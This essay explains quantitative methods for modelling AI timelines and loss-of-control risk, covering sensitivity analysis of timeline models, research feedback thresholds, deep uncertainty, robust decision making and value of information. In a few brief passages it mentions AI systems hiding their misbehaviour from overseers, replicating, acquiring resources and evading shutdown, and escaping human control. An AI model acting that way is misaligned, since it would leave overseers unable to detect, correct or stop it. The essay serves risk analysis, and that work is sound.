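With Lifland's median inputs, the new model's forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder was about five years later than the old model's. He and his colleagues attribute about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on AI research, partly because the old model had neglected diminishing returns. They attribute roughly one year to including the computing power needed for experiments, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, and one to revised estimates of other inputs. Changes to the model's structure therefore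 account for about three of the five years.

The full model has many inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) keeps only the core, which is roughly:

R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

growth in S per year = R × S^(1 − β)

R is research output, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, S is the efficiency of AI software, and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. If AI does 90% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other 10%, so each researcher counts as ten. The exponents α and ζ allow for diminishing returns to labour and computing power. A higher β means that each improvement in software makes further improvements harder to find. The share f rises with effective compute, C × S, at a rate that depends on another input, v.

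METR plotted the median year of 99% automation against each input while drawing all the others at random from their ranges. Because the other inputs vary too, this is a global method rather than a one-at-a-time analysis. It resembles a first-order index but uses medians instead of means. The date depended most on β and v, and the other inputs had modest effects. METR concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This suggests that the model's extra detail matters little, but the comparison doesn't test the core that the AI Futures Model shares with METR's simpler model.

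The AI Futures Project published a basic sensitivity analysis of the full model and put the five most influential inputs on the front page of its website. The important inputs for when an automated coder arrives include the current doubling time of the time horizon, whether successive doublings get easier or harder, and the time horizon an automated coder needs. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, making the time horizon's growth purely exponential delayed the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2029 to 2034.

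After the automated coder arrives, by far the most important input is how quickly AI improves at *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Kokotajlo set it at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1 on the model's scale. Replacing only Kokotajlo's value for this input with Lifland's increases the time between the automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

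Nine extra months could make loss of control much less likely. As an invented example, suppose each attempt to find and fix a dangerous flaw takes six months and has an independent 50% chance of success. One year allows two attempts, which leaves a 25% chance that the flaw remains. Extending that to 1.75 years allows a third, which lowers the chance to 12.5%. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because real attempts may well fail for the same reason.

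### What moved the forecast in April 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after changing two inputs. He lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR revised its measurements and new AI models continued the fast trend. He also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

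The project did not report how much of the shift came from each change, but a simplified calculation gives some idea. If the horizon starts at one hour (an invented figure) and doubles at a steady rate, it reaches each requirement in the time shown in the table.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of work | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 year of work | 60 months | 44 months |

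The two changes together save 25 months. The faster trend saves 19 months if applied first and 16 if applied second, while the lower requirement saves 9 months if applied first and 6 if applied second. The changes interact because each doubling that the lower requirement removes would have taken less time under the faster trend. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley effects do, attributes about 70% of the shift to the trend and 30% to the requirement.

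Some changes that Lifland later tried in the full model support the same conclusion. Raising Kokotajlo's doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 delayed the automated coder by four months, from June to October 2028. If the effect is roughly linear, a 1.5-month difference in doubling time would cause a delay of about a year. The whole shift was around a year and a half, so the requirement would account for the remaining half year or so.

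Lifland then raised the required horizon from 1 year to his own estimate of 125 years, which delayed the date by only another 14 months. A horizon 125 times as long requires seven more doublings, or 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. The delay is less than half that because doublings speed up in the model. People who disagree widely about the required horizon can therefore still give fairly similar dates if they accept this acceleration.

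Both changes came from unexpectedly good performance by new AI models, so a simulation of the dates should correlate the two inputs.

### Extrapolating the speed-up in coding

It's hard to say what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore adds two other ways to estimate when such a coder will arrive. The first extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The second, which the forecasters prefer, uses *coding uplift*, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

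The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If u is the current uplift, U is the uplift at which an automated coder arrives, and T is the doubling time, then

months until an automated coder = T × log₂[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median values are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. They give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The next table changes one input at a time to another figure mentioned in the update.

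| Change | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Current uplift is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |
| Current uplift is 4, as in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, as Anthropic's surveys suggest | 15 |
| Required uplift is 32, as in the full model | 25 |

Uncertainty about current uplift has the largest effect, with a range of 31 months. Experiments could reduce this uncertainty because it concerns the present, though earlier studies have shown that programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

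The forecasters combine the three methods with weights, which are as hard to justify as those for other models. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had chosen them. The forecasters acknowledge in the update that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

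The update also added the time developers need to train a new system to use new algorithms, whereas the earlier model had let AI systems benefit from them immediately. Including training time makes very fast takeoffs less likely, an effect that no analysis of the earlier model's inputs would have revealed. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a model of loss of control that uses these dates has to account for regulation and voluntary pauses separately.

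### The feedback threshold

AI that improves AI research creates a feedback loop, but the loop doesn't necessarily accelerate progress, because research may get harder faster than AI gets better at it. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for acceleration with an *elasticity*, ε, which is the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic improvement when the current level of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, with staff and computing power held constant. It includes every way that better algorithms lead to further improvement, including through more capable AI.

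If ε is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially. Its percentage growth rate rises over time if ε is above 1 and gradually falls if ε is below 1. With a constant ε, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − ε) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| ε | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years |
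| 0.75 | 19% longer | 25 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 16% shorter | 5.2 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

The same threshold appears in METR's simplified equations. If the automated share f follows a logistic curve, the factor 1 ÷ (1 − f) is proportional to effective compute raised to the power v close to full automation. Research output then grows with S^(αv), so software improves at a rate proportional to S^(1 − β + αv). Progress accelerates if αv is greater than β. The values of β and v largely determine which side of this threshold the model is on, which helps explain why METR found them to be the most important inputs.

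For the AI Futures Model, the project calculated what would happen after full automation of AI research if only research taste improved. With the median inputs of December 2025, each doubling of the speed-up in AI research takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the present strength of the loop, measuring capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. They rearranged the condition so that acceleration requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

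- *The return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- *The response of research to capabilities* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point.
- *The response of capabilities to efficiency* is about 6.5 ECI points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. A tenfold improvement therefore adds about 15 points.

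Research productivity must therefore rise by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

The best available figure is lower, at roughly 9% per point. It comes from Anthropic's staff, who reported a fourfold uplift after AI models had gained about 16 points (ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09). The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the response to capabilities is rising.

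This result is quite sensitive to the inputs. The cited estimates of algorithmic progress go as high as tenfold a year, and the productivity gain reported in a cited survey of technical workers was between 1.4 and 2 times. The next table substitutes some of these values and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Uplift of 2 | Uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
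| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The loop exceeds the threshold only when both inputs are high. That combination is probably too pessimistic, since uplift on particular tasks overstates the effect on research as a whole. But the table shows that the central estimate doesn't rule out acceleration. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link.

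A loop above the threshold may later fall below it because of a bottleneck. Suppose training has two parts that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Reducing that part's cost to zero would double overall efficiency, and then the gains would stop. A shortage of data or computing power for experiments could have a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms without improving much at other work, so an acceleration inside AI companies might not give AI the abilities it would need to escape human control.

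### Why a linear metamodel fails near the threshold

A regression metamodel gives each input a single slope, but feedback has very different effects on the two sides of the threshold. Suppose ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and the output is the time for ten doublings, as in the table of doubling times. With enough runs, the linear regression converges on

years ≈ 17.9 − 53 × (ε − 1)

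According to this equation, raising ε by 0.1 always shortens the time by 5.3 years. In the model, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 saves 28 years, and raising it from 1.4 to 1.5 saves about half a year. The equation's slope averages over fading and accelerating progress, so it is accurate for neither. At the threshold of ε = 1, the equation gives 17.9 years instead of the correct 10, and at ε = 1.5 it predicts that ten doublings take −8.6 years. Its R² is still 0.76, above the usual rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.7.

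The problem is worse if the output is the level of efficiency at a fixed date. With an ε of 1.5 and a first doubling of one year, efficiency becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. Real systems would reach some limit first. In the simulation, however, a few enormous values would dominate the variance, so the regression and the variance indices would depend mainly on where the modeller placed the limit.

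It's better to record whether each run accelerates or fades and find out which inputs determine that. The analyst can then fit a separate metamodel to each group of runs or use a tree ensemble. Taking the logarithm of the time also reduces the influence of the very slow runs.

The chance of fast progress may matter more for the risk of losing control than the average speed. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 40% chance that it would take more than three. If the risk of losing control is 40% when the step takes less than a year and 5% otherwise, the overall risk is 15.5%, and more than three quarters of it comes from the fast cases. A model that used only the median time, which is between one and three years, would give a risk of 5%.

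## When nobody agrees on the probabilities

As the regression example showed, an input's rank depends on the spread the modeller gives it, and for AI risk that spread is mostly opinion. People may also disagree about which model to use or how bad each outcome would be. This kind of disagreement is called deep uncertainty.

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, divide global sensitivity analysis into three steps: choosing the input distributions, running the model on samples from them, and computing the indices. They observe that much of the research covers the last two steps and leaves the first to the user. They also cite work in which changing the distributions changed the ranking of the inputs.

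This can easily happen with the product of capability, propensity and opportunity. Suppose a second panel of experts accepts all three means but thinks propensity is close to either 0 or 1, with a 60% chance that it is 0.04 and a 40% chance that it is 0.94. The mean is still 0.4, but the standard deviation rises from 0.20 to 0.44. A third panel favours no value and gives every input a uniform distribution from 0 to 1.

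| Distributions | Mean risk | Capability | Propensity | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.4% | 0.025 | 0.156 | 0.625 |
| Propensity all or nothing | 6.4% | 0.011 | 0.337 | 0.277 |
| All inputs even from 0 to 1 | 12.5% | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.243 |

The last three columns are first-order indices. Widening the distribution for propensity moves propensity from second place to first without changing the mean risk. The even distributions nearly double the mean risk and produce a three-way tie, even though they look neutral.

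Part of the ranking stays the same. Capability's index is 4% of opportunity's in both of the first two rows, because widening the distribution of one input in a product shrinks the first-order indices of all the others by the same factor. Similarly, Hart and Gremaud study "normalised" indices because the inputs' relative importance may be stable even when the indices aren't.

### Repeating the analysis without new runs

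The most direct response is to compute the indices under several sets of distributions, as in the table. If the model is slow, the analyst can reuse the old runs by giving more weight to those that the new distributions make more likely.

In the two-value version of the example, opportunity is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. Giving the runs with high opportunity a weight of 1.6 and the others a weight of 0.4 raises the probability of the high value to 80%. Opportunity's relative uncertainty then falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the same as propensity's. Opportunity therefore still ranks first as long as nobody gives the high value more than an 80% chance. Uneven weights make the estimates noisier, and here 10,000 weighted runs are about as precise as 7,400 equally weighted ones.

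An analyst who tries only a few alternatives may miss the one that matters, so Hart and Gremaud search for the worst case. They divide the input space into boxes and work out whether giving each box more weight would raise or lower an index. Then they change all the weights in whichever direction moves the index most, up to a chosen limit, and recompute the index from the existing runs. The search can also change combinations of inputs, so it may find a change smaller than the one above that still alters the ranking.

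Reweighting gives no information about input values that no run included. A follow-up, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018), therefore suggests starting with a wide interval for every input, with more probability near the best estimate, and then testing the indices under other distributions.

### Bounds instead of distributions

Experts who can't agree on a distribution may still agree on limits. Suppose they accept that capability is between 0.6 and 0.95, propensity between 0.1 and 0.8, and opportunity between 0.02 and 0.6. Risk is then between 0.1% (all three at their lowest) and 46% (all three at their highest). These bounds don't depend on a distribution or on the inputs being independent.

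The analyst can rank the inputs by fixing one at a time and measuring how much the interval shrinks. Fixing opportunity at 0.2 narrows it by 69%, fixing propensity at 0.4 by 51%, and fixing capability at 0.8 by 16%. But the ranking now depends on the end points, which are usually the values experts have thought about least.

Limits on the means are often more useful. If the experts put mean capability between 0.7 and 0.9, mean propensity between 0.3 and 0.5, and mean opportunity between 0.1 and 0.3, and the inputs are independent, mean risk is between 2.1% and 13.5%. The chance that the risk is 50% or more is then at most 27%, because if it were any higher, those cases alone would push the mean above 13.5%.

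If the inputs aren't assumed to be independent, mean risk could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. As with the bowtie's barriers, the smallest factor sets the upper limit, and here that factor is opportunity, whose mean is at most 0.3. Such bounds reflect disagreement accurately, but they often don't settle a decision. For example, a regulator who forbids deployments with a mean risk above 20% could permit this one if the inputs were independent, but couldn't decide if their dependence were unknown.

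### Choosing a policy that holds up

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making as an alternative to planning for a best-estimate future. The analyst starts with several candidate policies and runs the model for each of them over thousands of combinations of inputs. The analyst then identifies where each policy fails, uses those failures to improve the policies, and tests them again. The aim is to find a policy that performs acceptably under almost all of these combinations, even if it is rarely the best.

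With only a few policies and futures, the comparison fits in a small table. The costs below are invented, and lower is better.

| Policy | Cost if alignment is easy | Cost if alignment is hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0 | 100 | 65 |
| Deploy with strict monitoring | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Delay | 35 | 35 | 35 |

A policy's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best policy for that future. If alignment is hard, the best policy is to delay, which costs 35, so deploying now has a regret of 65. Someone minimising worst-case regret would choose monitoring. A more cautious rule, max-min, compares policies only by their worst outcomes. It favours delay because 35 is slightly better than 40, even though delay would waste 25 units if alignment turned out to be easy. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine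 the economy and the climate, finds max-min often too conservative for this reason. It also notes that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique answer.

A policy can also include planned changes of course. The analyst chooses signposts, which are observable events that show the world is heading for a future where the current policy fails, and prepares a response to each. A forum proposal, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, recommends this for AI governance but warns that where the parties keep important information secret, a signpost may appear only when it is already time to act. Signposts for loss of control could appear just as late if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

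### Finding the dangerous region

When a policy fails in thousands of runs, the analyst needs a short description of what those runs have in common. In scenario discovery, the analyst searches for simple limits on the inputs that separate those runs from the rest. Froolow did something similar by eye when he compared his safe and dangerous worlds.

If capability, propensity and opportunity each range evenly from 0 to 1, and a case counts as dangerous when their product exceeds 0.1, then 40% of cases are dangerous. A rule for picking out the dangerous cases can be scored on coverage, the share of all dangerous cases it captures, and density, the share of the cases it captures that are dangerous.

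| Rule | Cases selected | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| One chosen input above 0.5 | 50% | 73% | 59% |
| Two chosen inputs above 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 81% |
| All three above 0.5 | 12.5% | 31% | 100% |
| All three above 0.3 | 34% | 78% | 92% |

Requiring three conditions at 0.5 instead of one raises the density from 59% to 100% but lowers coverage from 73% to 31%. The three-condition rule never gives a false alarm, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is already 0.125, but it misses more than two thirds of the dangerous cases. For a catastrophe, missing a dangerous case is usually much worse than a false alarm, so coverage should count for more than density when choosing a rule.

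The last row shows that the trade-off also depends on where the limits are. Three mild conditions beat one strict condition on both scores. When risk is a product of several inputs, it is high only if none of them is small, and a limit on one input can't rule out small values of the others.

PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method, searches for such rules automatically:

1. Start with a box that contains every case.
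2. For each input, try cutting off a thin slice of the cases in the box, for example the 5% with the lowest values or the 5% with the highest.
3. Keep the cut that leaves the highest density, and repeat until few cases remain.
4. Try moving the limits outwards again, in case an earlier cut went too far.
5. Plot coverage against density for all the boxes along the way, and let the analyst choose one.

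In the example, a case with any input below 0.1 can't be dangerous, so PRIM's first slices can raise all three limits to 0.1 without losing any dangerous cases. This increases the density from 40% to 56%. Immediately cutting one input at 0.5 would give a density of 59% but lose 27% of the dangerous cases, which is why PRIM is "patient" and takes small slices. After 0.1, every slice loses some dangerous cases, and raising the three limits together leads to the box at 0.3.

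A box can't follow a curved boundary exactly. If capability and propensity are both 1 and opportunity is 0.15, the risk is 15%, but the case falls outside the box at 0.3. With few runs, PRIM can also find boxes that fit only by luck, so they are worth testing on runs held back from the search.

Scenario discovery can also show which cases remain dangerous after a policy. If the policy halves any one of the three inputs, the product halves too, so a case stays dangerous only if its original product was above 0.2. The share of dangerous cases falls from 40% to 22%, and in every remaining case all three inputs were originally above 0.2. A second measure should therefore target those cases.

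### Applications to AI and climate policy

RAND, the American policy research institute where Lempert works, has applied robust decision making to AI, though not to catastrophe. Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation over thousands of scenarios, which varied the rate of automation, the productivity gains and how far production tasks depend on one another. The outputs were the growth of income and inequality. Whatever the objective, every one of the best packages included strong incentives to improve processes that are already automated. Whether a government should also encourage the automation of new tasks depended mostly on how hard those tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself.

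One of Sytsma's measures, robustness, is the probability of reaching the desired outcome across the scenarios, so it depends on which scenarios the analyst runs. Suppose one policy succeeds in 90% of easy scenarios and 30% of hard ones, while another succeeds in 55% of both. With equal numbers of easy and hard scenarios, the first policy scores 60%, which is higher than the second. Its score falls to 42%, below the second, if four fifths of the scenarios are hard. The densities in the table above have the same limitation. They are shares of the cases sampled, and are probabilities only for someone who believes the even distributions are correct.

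There seems to be no published application of these methods to loss of control. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* reports no known use of them in AI governance and proposes building a shared open-source model for think tanks. It also warns that organisations relying on the same base model may all fail in the same way.

Climate research is further along. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) studies models built from components whose probabilities researchers don't agree on. It averages over the uncertain parameters within each version of the model but keeps the versions separate, then chooses the emissions policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. As its title indicates, the robust policy cuts emissions faster. A similar study of AI could average over the step probabilities in Carlsmith's chain, Froolow's race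 and the bowtie, then compare policies across the three structures. Most of the work would be adding the policies to the models, which would have to come first.

### Scenarios that no model contains

All these methods vary the inputs of an existing model, so none of them can find a route to catastrophe that the modeller left out. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting the work between two groups. One writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened, and the other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how often each would occur and how much it would cost.

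Part of the idea comes from American terrorism insurance. The government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the time and the wind. Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency send out AI scenarios in the same way. The agency would collect estimates of both frequency and loss, combine them with data on real events, publish the result and repeat the process with a new scenario.

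Each story adds its frequency times its average loss to the total expected loss. With invented figures, a disaster expected once in 200 years that costs $100 billion adds $0.5 billion a year. If analysts who do no systematic speculation have a 20% chance of thinking of it anyway, they will underestimate the expected loss by $0.4 billion a year on average.

The separation is meant to restrain fear as well as complacency, since sceptical underwriters can give a frightening story a very low frequency. But the mathematical argument for this assumes that underwriters get better at correcting a story the more exaggerated it is. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the process can trigger an unjustified ban if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, and that people who have imagined many disasters may underestimate the ones they haven't.

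The chance of that exact bomb going off on that exact corner at 11 a.m. is practically zero, so the underwriters have to decide which broader class of events the story represents. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details matter but don't settle the question. If two stories represent overlapping classes, adding their losses counts some disasters twice. The proposal is still worth trying for loss of control, mainly to find missing paths. It can't resolve disagreement about probabilities, because the underwriters have to estimate those themselves, without a record of past losses.

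### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, can object that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. In the policy table, let p be the probability that alignment is hard. The expected loss is 100p for deploying now, 10 + 30p for monitoring, and 35 for delay. Monitoring has the lowest expected loss if p is between 14% and 83%. Anyone who chooses it is acting as if p were in that range, and anyone who follows max-min and chooses delay is acting as if p were at least 83%. Stating the probability would be more transparent and would let others criticise it.

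Another weakness of the regret rule is that adding a policy nobody would choose can change the choice among the others, which can't happen with expected costs. Suppose a fourth policy gains 60 units if alignment is easy and costs 200 if it is hard. Its largest regret is 165, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But adding it raises every other policy's regret by 60 if alignment is easy. Monitoring's largest regret becomes 70, deploying now stays at 65, and the rule switches to deploying now.

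These are good objections to letting regret alone decide the policy, but they are weaker against using robust decision making to help people who disagree reach a decision. Suppose one adviser puts p at 20% and another at 70%. They will probably never agree on a number, but they don't have to, because monitoring is the best policy under both estimates. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, similarly emphasizes using several models and working out solutions with the people affected.

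If the first adviser's figure were 5%, the two would no longer agree. That adviser would expect a cost of 5 from deploying now and 11.5 from monitoring, so monitoring would seem to waste 6.5 units. A Bayesian could average the two estimates to get 37.5%, which favours monitoring, but the advisers may well dispute how much weight each estimate should get. The table shows that monitoring remains the best choice unless the first adviser gets more than about 86% of the weight. This Bayesian calculation narrows the group's question from the value of p to whether the first adviser deserves that much weight.

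## Which answers would change an estimate or a decision

In the last example, monitoring was the best of the three policies whenever the probability that alignment is hard was between 14% and 83%. A study that moved the estimate from 30% to 60% therefore wouldn't change the policy. The value of information is the expected gain from learning an input's value before deciding. By this measure, a study has no value if none of its possible results could change the decision.

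### The value of learning one input

For a decision maker who wants the lowest expected cost, the formula is

value of learning input i = min E[C(d)] − E[min E[C(d) | Xᵢ]]

Here C(d) is the cost of decision d, Xᵢ is the input, and each minimum is over the available decisions. The first term is the expected cost of the decision that looks best now. The second is the expected cost if the decision maker learns Xᵢ before choosing the best decision, averaged over the values Xᵢ might take. The result can't be negative, because the decision maker can always ignore the value of Xᵢ.

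Take the version of the three-input example in which each input has two equally likely values. A catastrophe costs 100 units, and a precaution that halves the risk costs 4.

| What the decision maker learns | Risk | Cost without the precaution | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4% | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Capability is 0.64 | 5.1% | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| Capability is 0.96 | 7.7% | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Propensity is 0.2 | 3.2% | 3.2 | 5.6 |
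| Propensity is 0.6 | 9.6% | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Opportunity is 0 | 0% | 0 | 4.0 |
| Opportunity is 0.4 | 12.8% | 12.8 | 10.4 |

With no further information, the best choice is to skip the precaution. If propensity turns out to be high, which happens half the time, taking the precaution saves 0.8 units, so learning propensity is worth 0.4 units. If opportunity turns out to be high, which is equally likely, the precaution saves 2.4 units, so learning opportunity is worth 1.2 units.

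Learning the value of capability would not change the decision, although it would move the risk estimate up or down by a fifth. The precaution is worthwhile only when the risk is above 8%, and neither value of capability raises the risk above that level. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of anal cancer screening in women with cervical neoplasia* applies the same logic to deciding whether to add a screening test, where uncertainty matters because it can lead to the wrong choice.

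These values depend on the price of the precaution as well as on the inputs. The next table gives them for four prices.

| Cost of the precaution | Pays above a risk of | Capability | Propensity | Opportunity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3.5 | 7% | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 8% | 0 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 7 | 14% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

In the last row, learning any one input is worth nothing, but learning all three is worth 0.65. Learning just propensity and opportunity is also worth 0.65, because the risk is 19.2% when both are high. An analyst who valued the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that research was pointless.

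Real studies are also imperfect. *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* (Madan, Ades and colleagues, 2014) describes the value of perfect information about inputs as an upper limit on what a new study of them could gain. At the original price of 4, a study of opportunity that was right 80% of the time would be worth 0.56 units, compared with 1.2 for a perfect study. At 60% accuracy it would be worth nothing, because even a result of "high" would leave the risk at 7.7%, which would not change the decision.

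The method also needs a value for the loss from a catastrophe. *Estimating the expected value of partial perfect information in health economic evaluations* explains that health economists put health and money on one scale by asking how much a decision maker would pay for a unit of health. People disagree very widely about the value to use for an AI catastrophe. If the loss were set at 1,000 units instead of 100, the precaution would be worth taking at any risk above 0.8%, and only learning that opportunity is zero could change the decision.

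### Estimating the value from existing runs

The obvious way to compute the value for a larger model is to nest one simulation inside another. The outer simulation draws a value for the input of interest, and the inner one draws all the other inputs many times to find the average cost of each decision. With a thousand draws at each level, the model has to run a million times. In *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013) attribute the small number of published examples that value a proposed trial to this computational burden. They replace the nested simulation with a regression. In 2014 they published a version that computes the value of learning inputs exactly.

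The regression is a metamodel like the one used for ranking inputs, but its output is the net benefit of a decision. For the precaution, the net benefit in each run is 50 × risk − 4. The analyst then follows these steps:

1. Regress the net benefit on the input of interest, using the Monte Carlo runs already available.
2. Read off the fitted value for each run. It estimates the average net benefit given that run's value of the input.
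3. Replace negative fitted values with zero, because the decision maker would skip the precaution there.
4. Average the results, and subtract the average net benefit of the precaution without further information, or zero if that is negative.

In the two-value example, the fitted values for opportunity are −4 and 2.4. Replacing −4 with zero and averaging gives 1.2. For capability, both fitted values are negative, so the average is zero. If the inputs follow the beta distributions used earlier, the values are 0 for capability, 0.35 for propensity and about 1.0 for opportunity. (Capability is worthless even then, because the average risk at the highest possible capability is exactly 8%.)

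A straight line is enough for a product of independent inputs, but not in general. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* regresses the number of strokes that a transport policy would prevent on the share of air pollution that comes from transport. It uses a flexible curve because most relationships are not linear, although a straight line would have been enough in that case. According to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, one standard software package uses a sum of smooth curves for up to four inputs and a Gaussian process for five or more. Near the break-even point, random wiggles in the fitted curve can make the precaution look worthwhile where it isn't, and step 3 counts those errors as gains.

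Analysts can also estimate the value of learning about several inputs together. *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* groups inputs partly by whether one study could measure them all. The same rule would make sense for the bowtie model, whose published sensitivity ranking depended on arbitrary groups.

Someone who only wants a precise estimate, and has no decision to make, can use the first-order index instead.

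### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran two studies to find out which answers would change people's minds about AI risk. The studies collected forecasts between 2022 and 2023, so they predate the AI systems of the last few years.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

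The participants read background material, argued online and held moderated video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the reactions of policymakers and the public to AI risk that spring, not the discussions. Both groups could describe the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

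Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for "cruxes", mostly questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers might change someone's estimate. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these. The researchers then developed the most promising ones into four more rigorous questions, and participants spent about an hour on each. For each question, they gave the probability of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if so. The researchers calculated the risk for a "no" from those figures.

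Their measure of informativeness compares a question with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe happens. It amounts to

score = 1 − [P(yes) × H(risk if yes) + P(no) × H(risk if no)] ÷ H(risk now)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures the uncertainty in a probability p. In one of the study's examples, a forecaster puts the risk at 20%. She expects a "yes" with a probability of 35%, which would raise the risk to 28%, while a "no" would lower it to 15.7%. The score is 2.1%.

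This measure involves no decision, so it is closer to a first-order index than to the value of information in the precaution example. Scores look low because they are measured against knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. In the two-value example, learning the value of capability would score 0.6%, propensity 4% and opportunity 20%. Learning all three exactly would score only 24%, since chance would still determine whether the catastrophe happened.

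The table shows some of the most informative questions that resolve by 2030. Each figure is a separate group median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Group | Question | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% |
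| Concerned | Will major powers be officially at war for a year? | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% |
| Concerned | Will evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.4% |
| Sceptics | Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Sceptics | The same question about replication and shutdown | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
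| Sceptics | Will superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100? | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.5% |

A question about very fast economic growth scored higher for the concerned group, at 8.9%, but it runs to 2070. Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. For example, the median member of each group would learn nothing from whether US economic growth averages 4% up to 2030, or whether the US government requires testing before deployment.

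### How much of the gap an answer would close

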